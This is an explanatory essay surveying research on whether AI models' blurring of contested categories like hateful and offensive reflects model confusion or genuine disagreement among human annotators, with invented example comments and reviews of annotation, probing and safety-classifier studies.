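# Model confusion or human disagreement? Judging how AI models represent contested categories such as toxic, harmful and fair

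## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI systems sort text into categories such as toxic, hateful, harmful or fair. They learn these categories from examples labelled by people, who often give the same example different labels. When a trained model seems to blur two similar categories, it may have failed to learn the difference, or it may have accurately reproduced disagreement among the people who labelled its examples.

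In an invented example, someone comments on a local news report about a street festival that an immigrant community holds every summer: "Great, another weekend of these people screaming and leaving their rubbish everywhere. Go home already." Ten people each pick one label for the comment. Five choose hate speech, four choose offensive but not hateful, and one chooses neither. The five might take "go home" as an order to leave the country. The four might read the comment as a rude complaint about noise from someone who wants the party to end, and the tenth might see ordinary grumbling.

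A language model then gives the comment a 50 per cent chance of being hate speech, 40 per cent merely offensive and 10 per cent neither. Researchers find that the model's internal representations of "hateful" and "offensive" lie close together. Is anything wrong with the model?

An exact match between the model's numbers and the vote on one comment isn't enough to answer no. Suppose half of all the labels in the training data were hate speech, 40 per cent offensive and 10 per cent neither. A model that had not learned to tell the categories apart, and gave every comment those same proportions, would produce the same three numbers here.

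### Annotators, votes and contested categories

The ten people are annotators, people who assign labels to texts or to a model's responses. An item's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label, which for this comment is 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Most datasets keep only the majority label, the label chosen by the largest number of annotators. Here that is hate speech, although five votes out of ten are a plurality rather than a strict majority. If one of those five annotators had chosen offensive instead, the majority label would have been offensive. A model trained only on majority labels gets the same signal from this comment as from one that all ten annotators labelled hate speech.

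The loss is harmless for some questions. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that "Does this image contain a bird?" has a single right answer but doubts that "Is this comment toxic?" does. Toxic is a contested category, meaning that competent people disagree about how to apply it, partly because doing so involves a value judgment.

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared the claim that a picture is painted in oil rather than tempera with the claim that it is a work of art. People who dispute the first claim agree on what the words mean and could settle the matter by inspecting the paint. People who dispute the second may disagree about what deserves to be called a work of art. For Gallie, people use a concept like "work of art" to judge the worth of something with several parts, which they can weigh differently. He adds that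 such a concept stays open to revision as circumstances change, and that each side knows others contest its use of the word.

Gallie was writing about achievements such as art and democracy, so his account fits "hateful" only loosely. His point about weighing still applies fairly well, since one annotator looks mainly at the words, another at the target, and a third at what the writer probably meant. The account fits fairness more closely. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes fairness as essentially contested and argues that disputes that seem to be about how to measure it are about what it is.

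Gallie also considered the objection that the parties to such a dispute may just be using one word for two different concepts. The same problem can arise with labelled data, because definitions of hate speech differ between research projects, laws and platform policies, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out. The survey in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave its participants fairly sharp definitions. It defined hate speech as expressing hatred towards a group or individual on the basis of protected attributes such as race or religion, and offensive language as containing offensive terms without targeting any particular group.

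Other projects have defined their terms less consistently. Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity, publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the instructions for annotators let them label a comment toxic if it had either feature. Two annotators could follow those instructions carefully and still use different criteria.

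A language model turns the text it processes into activations, which are long lists of numbers. These numbers are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A model has an internal notion of "hateful" if its activations differ between hateful texts and others in a regular way that a tool can detect. Two notions are close when the numerical differences that mark them are nearly the same.

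### Five places an overlap can come from

An overlap between "hateful" and "offensive", whether in the model's answers or in its activations, can have any of these sources, and often more than one:

1. The categories really do apply together.
2. People disagree.
3. Some labels are mistakes.
4. The model has not learned the difference.
5. The measuring tool creates the overlap.

Most hateful comments are offensive too. The form in the example hid this, because it allowed each annotator one answer, and some of the five who chose hate speech would probably have ticked "offensive" as well. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes a task without that restriction. The labeller, in this case a language model, gave each tweet one answer on offensive language and a separate one on hate speech, so a tweet could receive both. (A sample tweet that boasts about a new apartment, with a vulgar word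 thrown in, counts as offensive and not as hate speech.)

Something similar happens between annotators. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset for reasoning about toxic comments in context, separates out disagreements that are only apparent, because the other answers are also correct. If this fully explains the overlap, the model doesn't need fixing, because a model that has learned the categories properly should have substantially overlapping representations of those that usually occur together.

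Real disagreement is also common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the individual votes in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the training portion, the annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test portion, 405 (42.6 per cent) split the annotators only between hate speech and offensive, so they disagreed about how bad those posts were.

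Retraining the model won't help with posts like these if there is no agreed answer for it to learn. Someone has to decide whose view counts: the largest group's, everyone's in proportion, that of the people the comment is about, or that of whoever wrote the platform's policy. Until they decide, "the model got it wrong" has no definite meaning for such a post.

Annotators can also simply make mistakes. The tenth annotator may have skipped the headline and taken "these people" for a crowd of rowdy students. Plank distinguishes slips of attention from what the paper calls human label variation, in which people give their best judgment and still differ. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give an example from AI safety data, where annotators told to judge only a chatbot's response sometimes judge the user's request too. The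 remedy for such errors is to clean the data and train annotators better.

However, cleaning the data does damage if the minority votes were sincere. A team that deletes the four "offensive" votes as noise has decided a dispute, perhaps without noticing it. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish between mistakes, unclear instructions and differences in values, and they object to majority voting because it treats all three alike. They also concede that unclear instructions and differences in values overlap. A rule against "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some, and whoever clarifies the rule has to take a side. Researchers also can't always identify a mistake from the votes alone. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split could come from one annotator misreading the post.

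Only the fourth source is model confusion in the strict sense, a failure to separate categories that the chosen standard separates. Researchers should look for it in easy cases. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* gave participants two such cases. One was a call to deport every member of a religion on the ground that they are all terrorists, and the other was a crude put-down telling somebody to grow up. If a model can't separate examples like these, human disagreement about the festival comment doesn't explain the failure, and the model needs retraining, perhaps on more or better-chosen examples.

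A measurement inside a model rarely supports only one explanation. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compared how language models represent hate speech and other text, using 100 sentences of each from a single corpus, and found almost no separation between the two. The paper suggests that annotators' difficulty with hate speech may have a counterpart in the models' geometry. But the same result would appear if the models had not learned the distinction, or if they had but the measurement, which compares whole groups of sentences, was too coarse to detect it.

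The tool can also produce an artificial overlap. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and each one learned to tell ten harmful requests of its kind from ten harmless ones. Each probe yields a direction in the space of activations, roughly the line along which the harmful requests differ from the harmless ones. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation across all 55 directions.

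All 55 probes used harmless requests from the same general-purpose dataset, so each could succeed by detecting whatever separates harmful requests from ordinary ones, without having to distinguish racial hatred from job fraud. This may explain why the results, taken at face value, imply that the model can hardly distinguish the two, which is difficult to believe.

Tools can also make one notion look like two. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that different methods of extracting a "harm" direction from the same layer of a model gave nearly perpendicular directions. Yet these directions still detected harmful requests well when the methods were swapped, scoring between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the angle between two directions depends partly on how they were extracted. To check whether a tool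 is producing an overlap, researchers can try a different one, such as a probe trained to tell hateful comments from merely offensive ones, and see whether the overlap remains.

### Where these categories do their work

Developers build such categories into the tools they use to train and police AI models, the oldest of which are filters. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective API to remove supposedly toxic text from training data, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. According to its makers, an early version of the service scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. When developers use one such tool for both jobs, its errors compound, because it removes harmless text about gay people from the training data and then gives a better score to a model that avoids the subject. Google is closing the service at the end of 2026, but the models and published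 results that relied on it remain.

Safety classifiers, which screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, now do much of this work. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one from the developers of the Qwen models. The classifier groups hate speech, offensive language, insults and other content under a single category of unethical acts, so the ten annotators' main disagreement would not arise. It also has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application.

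The developers trained some models on a mix rich in safe examples and others on a mix rich in unsafe ones, and labelled an item "controversial" where the models conflicted. An item could therefore receive the label without any two people having disagreed about it, even though the name suggests human disagreement.

The classifier's score depends heavily on whether controversial cases count as safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, a public test of user prompts, the largest version scores 68.9 out of 100 if they count as unsafe and 82.8 if they count as safe. On Aegis, another public test, the same model scores 91.4 if they count as unsafe and 76.0 if they count as safe. The two tests use different standards for what counts as unsafe, so a developer who looked at only one could easily mistake a difference of policy for a defect in the model.

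The Qwen team also used the classifier's verdicts to train a chatbot. Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's responses, serve the same purpose more generally. Whatever a reward model has learned about "harmful" affects how another model behaves.

Some monitors read a model's activations, so the question also applies to its internal representations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has combined linear probes with separate safety classifiers, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). Demand for such monitors is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output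 may reveal less.

Probes of this kind learn from examples labelled yes or no, and the hard cases are examples that look alike but have different labels. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in that field look very much like those that security engineers make when defending a system. If the monitor confuses the two, it will either hold up the engineers or let some attackers through.

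## Why people give the same text different labels

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works on disagreement between annotators and traces it to the text, the labelling task and the annotators.

### Unclear texts and missing context

On its own, "Oh, that's just perfect" can be praise or sarcasm. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a text that the same annotator might call offensive the first time and harmless the second.

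In a study of a less charged task, four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs than for the rest. Two months later, the annotators reviewed the labels and the reasons they had written down. The odds that they rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, so an unusual label on an ambiguous pair was weak evidence of a mistake. Both figures call for some caution because the researchers used the annotations to identify the ambiguous pairs.

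Other texts are unclear only because context is missing, like the festival comment without its headline. Several experiments have compared labels given with and without the surrounding conversation, and have found effects of very different sizes. When Menini and colleagues (2021) had annotators relabel a Twitter dataset with the conversation in view, the share of posts labelled abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that context changed the labels of only 13 of 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, nine of them to toxic.

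Context can also shift labels in either direction. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reports that context usually made no difference to a post's toxicity score and, where it did, usually lowered it. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), added context tended to change labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and from toxic to harmless for posts about other groups. All these experiments measure how much labels change when context is added, so they are only indirect evidence about disagreement between people, although a label that flips when a headline is added was probably a guess.

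### The form the annotator fills in

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising or "allow" it. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling form has a similar effect. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a form for labelling 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples and could call a tweet hateful, offensive, both or neither. Only the arrangement of the questions differed. Three people labelled each tweet in every version.

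| Version of the form | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The highest rate of hate speech labels was a quarter higher than the lowest, even though the tweets and definitions were the same. Tiredness may explain part of the pattern. People who had first labelled their whole batch for hate speech called fewer tweets offensive than people who started with offence.

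The majority labels also differed between versions of the form. For hate speech, agreement between the majority labels from any two versions was between 0.48 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of this disagreement would have appeared between any two groups of three annotators using the same form, but the experiment did not repeat any version, so it cannot show how much.

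Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version. The copies trained on the one-screen labels were slightly less accurate at recognising offensive tweets than the others (77.2 per cent against 79.2 to 80.2). Their predictions also agreed less with those of the other models (0.68 to 0.75) than the other four sets agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen form is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. The layout merely added noise if each tweet has one true label, but if all five sets of labels are equally valid, whoever designed the form changed what the model learned to classify as offensive.

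They left open whether language models that label text are also sensitive to layout. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found in *Rating the Raters* that some are. They gave nine models ten questions about the hatefulness of each comment, then reversed the order of the questions. The four least capable models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of going one step up the scale fell by almost half.

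The answer options also affect how much people's labels vary. Xu and Jurgens report that finer rating scales produce more variation than yes-or-no questions. In the corpus that Sachdeva and Boudol used, the question of whether a comment called for genocide originally had five answers. The corpus's creators merged them into two after finding that the five didn't work properly as a scale.

Giving annotators a definition doesn't necessarily help much. Ross and colleagues showed annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, but their judgments moved only partway towards it, and their agreement was just 0.29 (recounted in Sang and Stanton, 2021, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*).

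### Drawing the line differently, or meaning something different

People also disagree when the text is clear and they all use the same form. The table below shows whether three imaginary annotators judged each of five comments about the festival to be hateful. The comments are ordered from the mildest attack on the community to the most severe.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Who the hell plays drums at two in the bloody morning?" | no | no | yes |
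| 2. "That lot always leave the park in a state." | no | no | no |
| 3. "They should hold it in their own country." | yes | no | no |
| 4. "They're filthy bloody animals, all of them." | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. "With respect, the town should remove these families, by force if necessary." | yes | yes | no |

Ana and Ben both judge how badly a comment attacks people for who they are, and they would rank the five comments in the same order, from mildest to worst. Ana labels the third comment and everything above it hateful, while Ben starts at the fourth. This is a threshold difference. If Ben lowered his threshold by one comment, his labels would match Ana's.

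Carla judges how abusive the wording is. She calls the swearing in comment 1 hateful and the polite proposal in comment 5 not hateful, while Ana does the reverse. Ana couldn't match Carla's labels by becoming stricter or more lenient, because any threshold on Ana's ranking that counts comment 1 as hateful also counts comment 5. Ana and Carla have a sense difference, meaning that they use the word "hateful" for two different properties.

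Only Carla holds a different concept from Ana. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, the psychologists Verheyen and Storms (2013) illustrate this with height. If one person calls a woman tall from 175 centimetres and another only from 180, both are still talking about height. Saying that Ana and Ben also have different concepts, because they apply the word to different comments, would hide a difference that matters for a model. A model can reproduce both Ana's and Ben's labels with a single score for each comment and a separate cut-off for each person, but it needs a second score to reproduce Carla's as well.

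Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, put this into a formula. If a comment sits at position b on the scale and an annotator's threshold is t, then

probability of a "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(t − b))

Suppose comment 3 is at position 1, Ana's threshold is 0 and Ben's is 2. The probability of a yes is 73 per cent for Ana and 27 per cent for Ben. When people differ in threshold, t varies between them but every comment keeps the same position, whereas a difference in sense changes the positions of the comments.

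Verheyen and Storms looked for both kinds of disagreement in the answers of 250 students, who decided which of 24 items belonged to each of eight everyday categories. For fruits, vegetables and furniture, different thresholds were enough to explain the disagreements. For the other five categories, the students fell into groups that ranked the items differently. On sports they split almost evenly into a group more inclined to count darts and a group more inclined to count hiking, presumably because one cared about rules and the other about effort. The two groups' rankings of sports still correlated at 0.91, so people can use a word in different senses and agree on most cases.

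However, two people can rank items differently even when they use a word in the same sense. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms point out that two people may both think a profession requires effort but disagree about how much effort testing video games takes. Similarly, someone who shares Ana's criterion but takes comment 5 for satire would rank it lower than she does.

The best evidence on hate speech concerns annotators' thresholds for calling a comment hateful. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 annotators. Each annotator rated 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set, which let the researchers place everyone's threshold on one scale. They estimated these thresholds with a reliability of 94 per cent. They argue that annotators with very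 different thresholds should label the same comment differently, and that each annotator's consistency is a better test of quality than agreement between annotators.

But their method assumes that all annotators rank comments in the same order, and they removed some annotators partly because those annotators' answers fit the model poorly. Carla's answers would fit poorly too. The study therefore shows that people's thresholds for hate speech vary, but it doesn't show how many people mean something else by the term.

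Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on this human scale and found that all nine had lower thresholds than the median annotator, meaning they flagged comments more readily. A lower threshold doesn't fully explain the models' labels, because they were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech" but generally slower than expected to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence.

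Vote counts can't show whether annotators differ in threshold or in sense. Muhumuza and colleagues interpret the many splits between "hate speech" and "offensive" in HateXplain as disagreements about thresholds, but a difference of sense can also split votes, as it would for Ana and Carla on comment 5. Sang and Stanton gathered 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed researchers and arrived at eight aspects that people consider, including the target, the speaker's intention and the effect on the person attacked. An annotator who looks for intention could easily differ in sense from one who looks for effect, and so rank the same comments differently. In Sang and Stanton's test with 170 annotators, judgements varied with age and personality, but each survey used only one hateful post and one neutral post, far too few to show how annotators rank comments.

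### How far people share a concept

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found that differences of sense are common even for ordinary words, which gives a dataset's designers reason to take them into account. The researchers asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants compared animals and the other half compared American politicians. Everyone answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

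The researchers then used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers and adds a new group only when the data justify it. With up to 100 people per word, they found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. The chance that two people shared a version ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. These numbers depend on treating a pattern of comparisons as a concept. Two people with different ideas of what a finch resembles may still call the same birds finches, so the numbers don't directly measure how often people disagree over labels.

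Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They usually guessed about two thirds, whatever the true figure, and even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. This makes it hard to notice during labelling that people mean different things by the same word. Carla has no reason to ask what "hateful" means if she assumes that most people mean the same thing by it as she does.

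Expertise may not reduce disagreement either. In *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* (Dubova and Liu, 2026), 92 scientists and 99 members of the public rated descriptions of science, such as "a search for truth". The scientists disagreed with one another more than the members of the public did.

A newer method compares people's definitions directly. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 participants define nine everyday concepts, from plant and jacket to chess, in 100 to 150 characters each. A sentence encoder, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, placed definitions with similar meanings close together. For each concept, the researchers measured the distance between every pair of definitions on a scale from 0 to 1 and broke it down as

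distance = average distance + person 1's effect + person 2's effect + remainder

Sharedness is 1 minus the average distance. Idiosyncrasy is the proportion of the variation in distances that comes from the two personal effects, and it is high when some people's definitions are consistently far from everyone else's.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for plant to 0.847 for jacket. By the same calculation, even a typical definition of a rose and a typical definition of a jacket would score about 0.67, so these figures indicate less agreement than they might appear to. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 64.6 per cent for game to 72.5 per cent for jacket, which Durstewitz and Buehler take as support for the idea that people have stable personal versions of concepts. The data don't show that these versions are stable, because each person defined each concept only once. An oddly phrased definition would also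 be far from all the others.

The main weakness is that the measurements come from the encoder. It may react to wording as well as meaning, and four fifths of the participants were not native English speakers. Two other encoders gave broadly similar results, but they could have the same fault.

Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether they could use a person's definition of a concept to predict which of two descriptions that person would find more typical of it. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With another participant's definition they were right 60.6 per cent of the time, so the method picked up very little that was specific to the individual. It also can't detect thresholds, since Ana and Ben could write the same definition of hate speech and still draw the line in different places. And none of the nine concepts is contested in the way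 that "hateful" is.

### People who disagree with themselves

Xu and Jurgens also include annotator inconsistency in their taxonomy of causes. They cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Some annotators are tired or distracted, and some rush because they are paid by the item. Others make the same mistake repeatedly. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who believes sarcasm can be offensive but regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss." Such an annotator looks like someone with a high threshold for offensiveness, but would change the label once the sarcasm was pointed out.

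People can label the same item inconsistently because they change criteria, not only because they are careless. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, had 60 students sort the same items into categories in two separate sessions. The students often changed their answers, and the researchers attributed several of the changes to students switching criteria between sessions. Similarly, Ana might judge by the attack on the community one week and by the wording the next.

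Xu and Jurgens also count group identity, such as gender, race or political outlook, among the causes of disagreement that come from the annotator, though they warn that it doesn't reliably predict how an individual will label. They also acknowledge that the causes can't always be separated cleanly, because one can produce another. If a form asks whether the festival comments are hateful but doesn't define the word, Ana and Carla will each use their own understanding of it. Their disagreement over comment 5 then comes from both the form and a difference between them. A clear definition would remove it only if Carla were willing to apply a criterion that isn't her own.

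## Telling labelling mistakes from real differences of judgment

A two-to-one vote looks the same whether the third annotator misread the text or sincerely judged it differently, and collecting more votes doesn't help. Imagine a dataset with two possible labels, where everyone shares one view of hate speech but each annotator misreads one comment in ten. With three annotators per comment, the share of comments that split two to one is

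3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 27 per cent

The share is also 27 per cent if nobody misreads anything but one person in ten sincerely holds the other view of each comment. More annotators would give a better estimate of that one-in-ten rate, but would not show whether it came from mistakes or opinions.

Unanimous votes can mislead too. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators may agree because they all misinterpret the concept in the same way. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13 per cent of its data, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

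Researchers therefore need more than the votes to tell mistakes from disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues found that HateXplain annotators who chose different labels had often highlighted the same words as their reason, which is evidence against misreading. Researchers can also plant obvious errors and see who catches them. In the second round of reviews for *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, reviewers agreed on whether to accept an item only 49.7 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Yet the 20 reviewers who saw planted errors caught 79.8 per cent of them. They were probably not answering at random, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

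### Asking for reasons and checking them later

A more thorough approach is to ask annotators why they chose a label, and later ask them whether the reason still makes sense. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VARIERR NLI* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Their dataset, VariErr, contains the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues used to measure the effect of ambiguity.

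Four annotators labelled every pair. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

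In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the first sentence gives no upper limit, and both later stood by this. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, but each later rejected their own explanation, so neutral is the only label left. Two of the other annotators had accepted the explanation for contradiction, but the definition counts only the judgment of the person who wrote the explanation. This protects minority views, because other annotators can't overrule a label that its author still defends.

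The annotators had given 878 distinct labels to the 500 pairs, and 129 of these were errors, affecting 188 pairs (37.6 per cent). Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the annotators withdrew these errors. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so a good deal of sincere disagreement remained. The error rate may not apply elsewhere, because the pairs came from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

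Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether methods that took less work could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The scores below are average precision, which would be 100 if every error came ahead of every valid label.

| How the labels were ranked | Average precision |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.7 |
| Datamaps, which flags labels that a small model finds hard to learn | 22.8 |
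| GPT-4, given the explanations | 31.3 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 |
| Judgments of the explanations by the other annotators | 46.5 |
| Votes of the four annotators, with Datamaps breaking ties | 50.4 |

The annotators' votes identified mistakes better than any of the automatic methods used alone. A label that only one person chose is more likely to be a mistake than one that three people chose. But of the 100 labels that the four annotators' votes ranked as most suspicious, only 42 were errors. Deleting all 100 would have removed 58 labels that somebody still defended.

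Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) later tried to replace the annotators with language models in both rounds. In *EVADE*, they had four open-weight models write explanations for every plausible label and then score them. The best set-up reached an average precision of 26.8, below GPT-4's earlier 31.3, but GPT-4 had the advantage of scoring explanations written by the annotators. Stronger models have since come out, so neither figure shows what a current model could do.

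Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict how 100 people would label other sentence pairs. Removing the errors that the annotators had identified made these predictions worse. BERT's score for predicting labels, for example, fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Removing the labels that the language models rejected instead raised the score to between 0.59 and 0.64, though BERT's predicted proportions came no closer to the crowd's. The predictions may have worsened in the first case because part of the crowd would have defended some of the labels that an annotator disowned, such as contradiction in the preprints example.

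Annotators' explanations may also be unreliable. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. People can evidently find reasons for a choice they never made. So when an annotator approves an old explanation, that shows the label is defensible, but not why the annotator chose it.

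### Treating a label as a measurement

Chew and colleagues borrow an idea from survey research, where an answer is a true value plus several kinds of error. They describe the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

label = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

where f turns the quantities in brackets into a choice of category. The symbols have these meanings:

- μ_j is the reading of the item that people share.
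- δ_ij is the annotator's own stable departure from that reading. It shows up as relational alignment, meaning that some pairs of annotators regularly accept each other's labels and others don't.
- β_j is item difficulty, which affects everyone.
- ρ_i is annotator bias, a tendency that a person carries from item to item.
- σ_ijt is situational noise, such as tiredness on a particular afternoon.

If the correct answer is the same for everyone, δ is zero and any departure from μ is an error. If the correct answer differs from person to person, δ is part of what each person correctly reports, and only the other three terms are error.

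The difference between δ and ρ is important here, but it isn't always clear. Chew and colleagues give a strict or lenient labelling style as an example of ρ, but their example of δ is two people with different thresholds for offensiveness. Ben, who needs a worse attack than Ana does before he calls a comment hateful, fits both descriptions. If his truth differs from hers by the same amount on every comment, δ and ρ can have the same effect on his labels. Someone then has to decide whether to call his threshold a bias (ρ) or a point of view (δ).

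Chew and colleagues analysed VariErr under both assumptions. Assuming a single shared truth, they treated the label whose explanations had won the most approval as correct and counted every other label as an error. Errors then varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 in log-odds) than between annotators (0.30). Assuming that each annotator has their own truth, they counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. The pattern reversed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about three times the average annotator's odds of rejecting their own explanation.

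Chew and colleagues take this reversal to mean that stable differences between people drive the disagreement. But an annotator might reject many of their own labels because they worked carelessly the first time, or because they are unusually self-critical. Neither would mean that they understand the task differently from other annotators. The estimate of situational noise is even weaker, because nobody labelled the same pair twice and the estimate comes instead from scoring each label in two different ways.

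They also devised a more direct test of whether one truth or several fits better. It uses the judgments that annotators made of one another's explanations:

log-odds that judge k accepts labeller i's label for item j = constant + labeller i + judge k + item j + pair ik

The pair term measures whether two people accept each other's reasoning more often than you would expect from how persuasive one is and how lenient the other is. If most of the variation comes from the items, the labellers are probably all looking for the same right answer and finding some items hard. If labellers and pairs account for far more variation than items do, the assumption that there are several right answers fits better. A team could then keep each person's labels instead of trying to reach a consensus.

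In VariErr, the variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for labeller-judge pairs and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to the case of individual truths, though they expect most real tasks to be mixtures. The variances support this conclusion only modestly. Items accounted for about four times as much variance as pairs, and the judge variance mostly shows that some judges were stricter than others. The four annotators form only sixteen pairs, in four of which the labeller and judge are the same person, so part of the pair effect may come from people approving of their own explanations. Chew and colleagues add that two people may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. They describe the result as evidence for differing interpretations, not proof.

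Most datasets have no second round of judgments, so this test can't be used on them. Ivey and Gauch (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead use information about annotators' backgrounds. Their statistical model is designed to remove careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups, and on artificial data it recovered the correct labels better than standard ways of combining votes. The approach depends on background predicting opinion well, so someone who sincerely disagrees with most people of a similar background could easily look careless.

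### Working out each annotator's rule

Oesterling and colleagues use Annotator Policy Models to try to reconstruct the rule an annotator follows from the labels that person has already given. They don't ask annotators to explain their labels, because explanations are expensive to collect and may not be accurate.

The researchers begin with a list of concepts that might matter for safety. For their main tests, they had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in an existing dataset, then merged similar entries until 483 concepts remained. Software marks which of these concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. The marks show only that a text mentions something, such as a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful, since that is the judgment the researchers want to learn about.

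They then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and labels a text unsafe when the total is high enough. The other learns a rule made of alternatives, such as "unsafe if it mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it contains a slur". Both versions treat a text as safe by default, and no concept can make it safer. This makes it awkward to represent an annotator who accepts slurs in quotations. The rule can't include an exception for quotations, so the concept list would need an entry such as "slur used as an insult".

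Because all the rules draw on the same set of concepts, researchers can compare two annotators by listing the concepts that appear in only one of their rules. Oesterling and colleagues checked this with two artificial annotators based on GPT-4o. They told "Alice" to treat content about weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat content about drugs as safe. As expected, the concepts found only in Alice's rule all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

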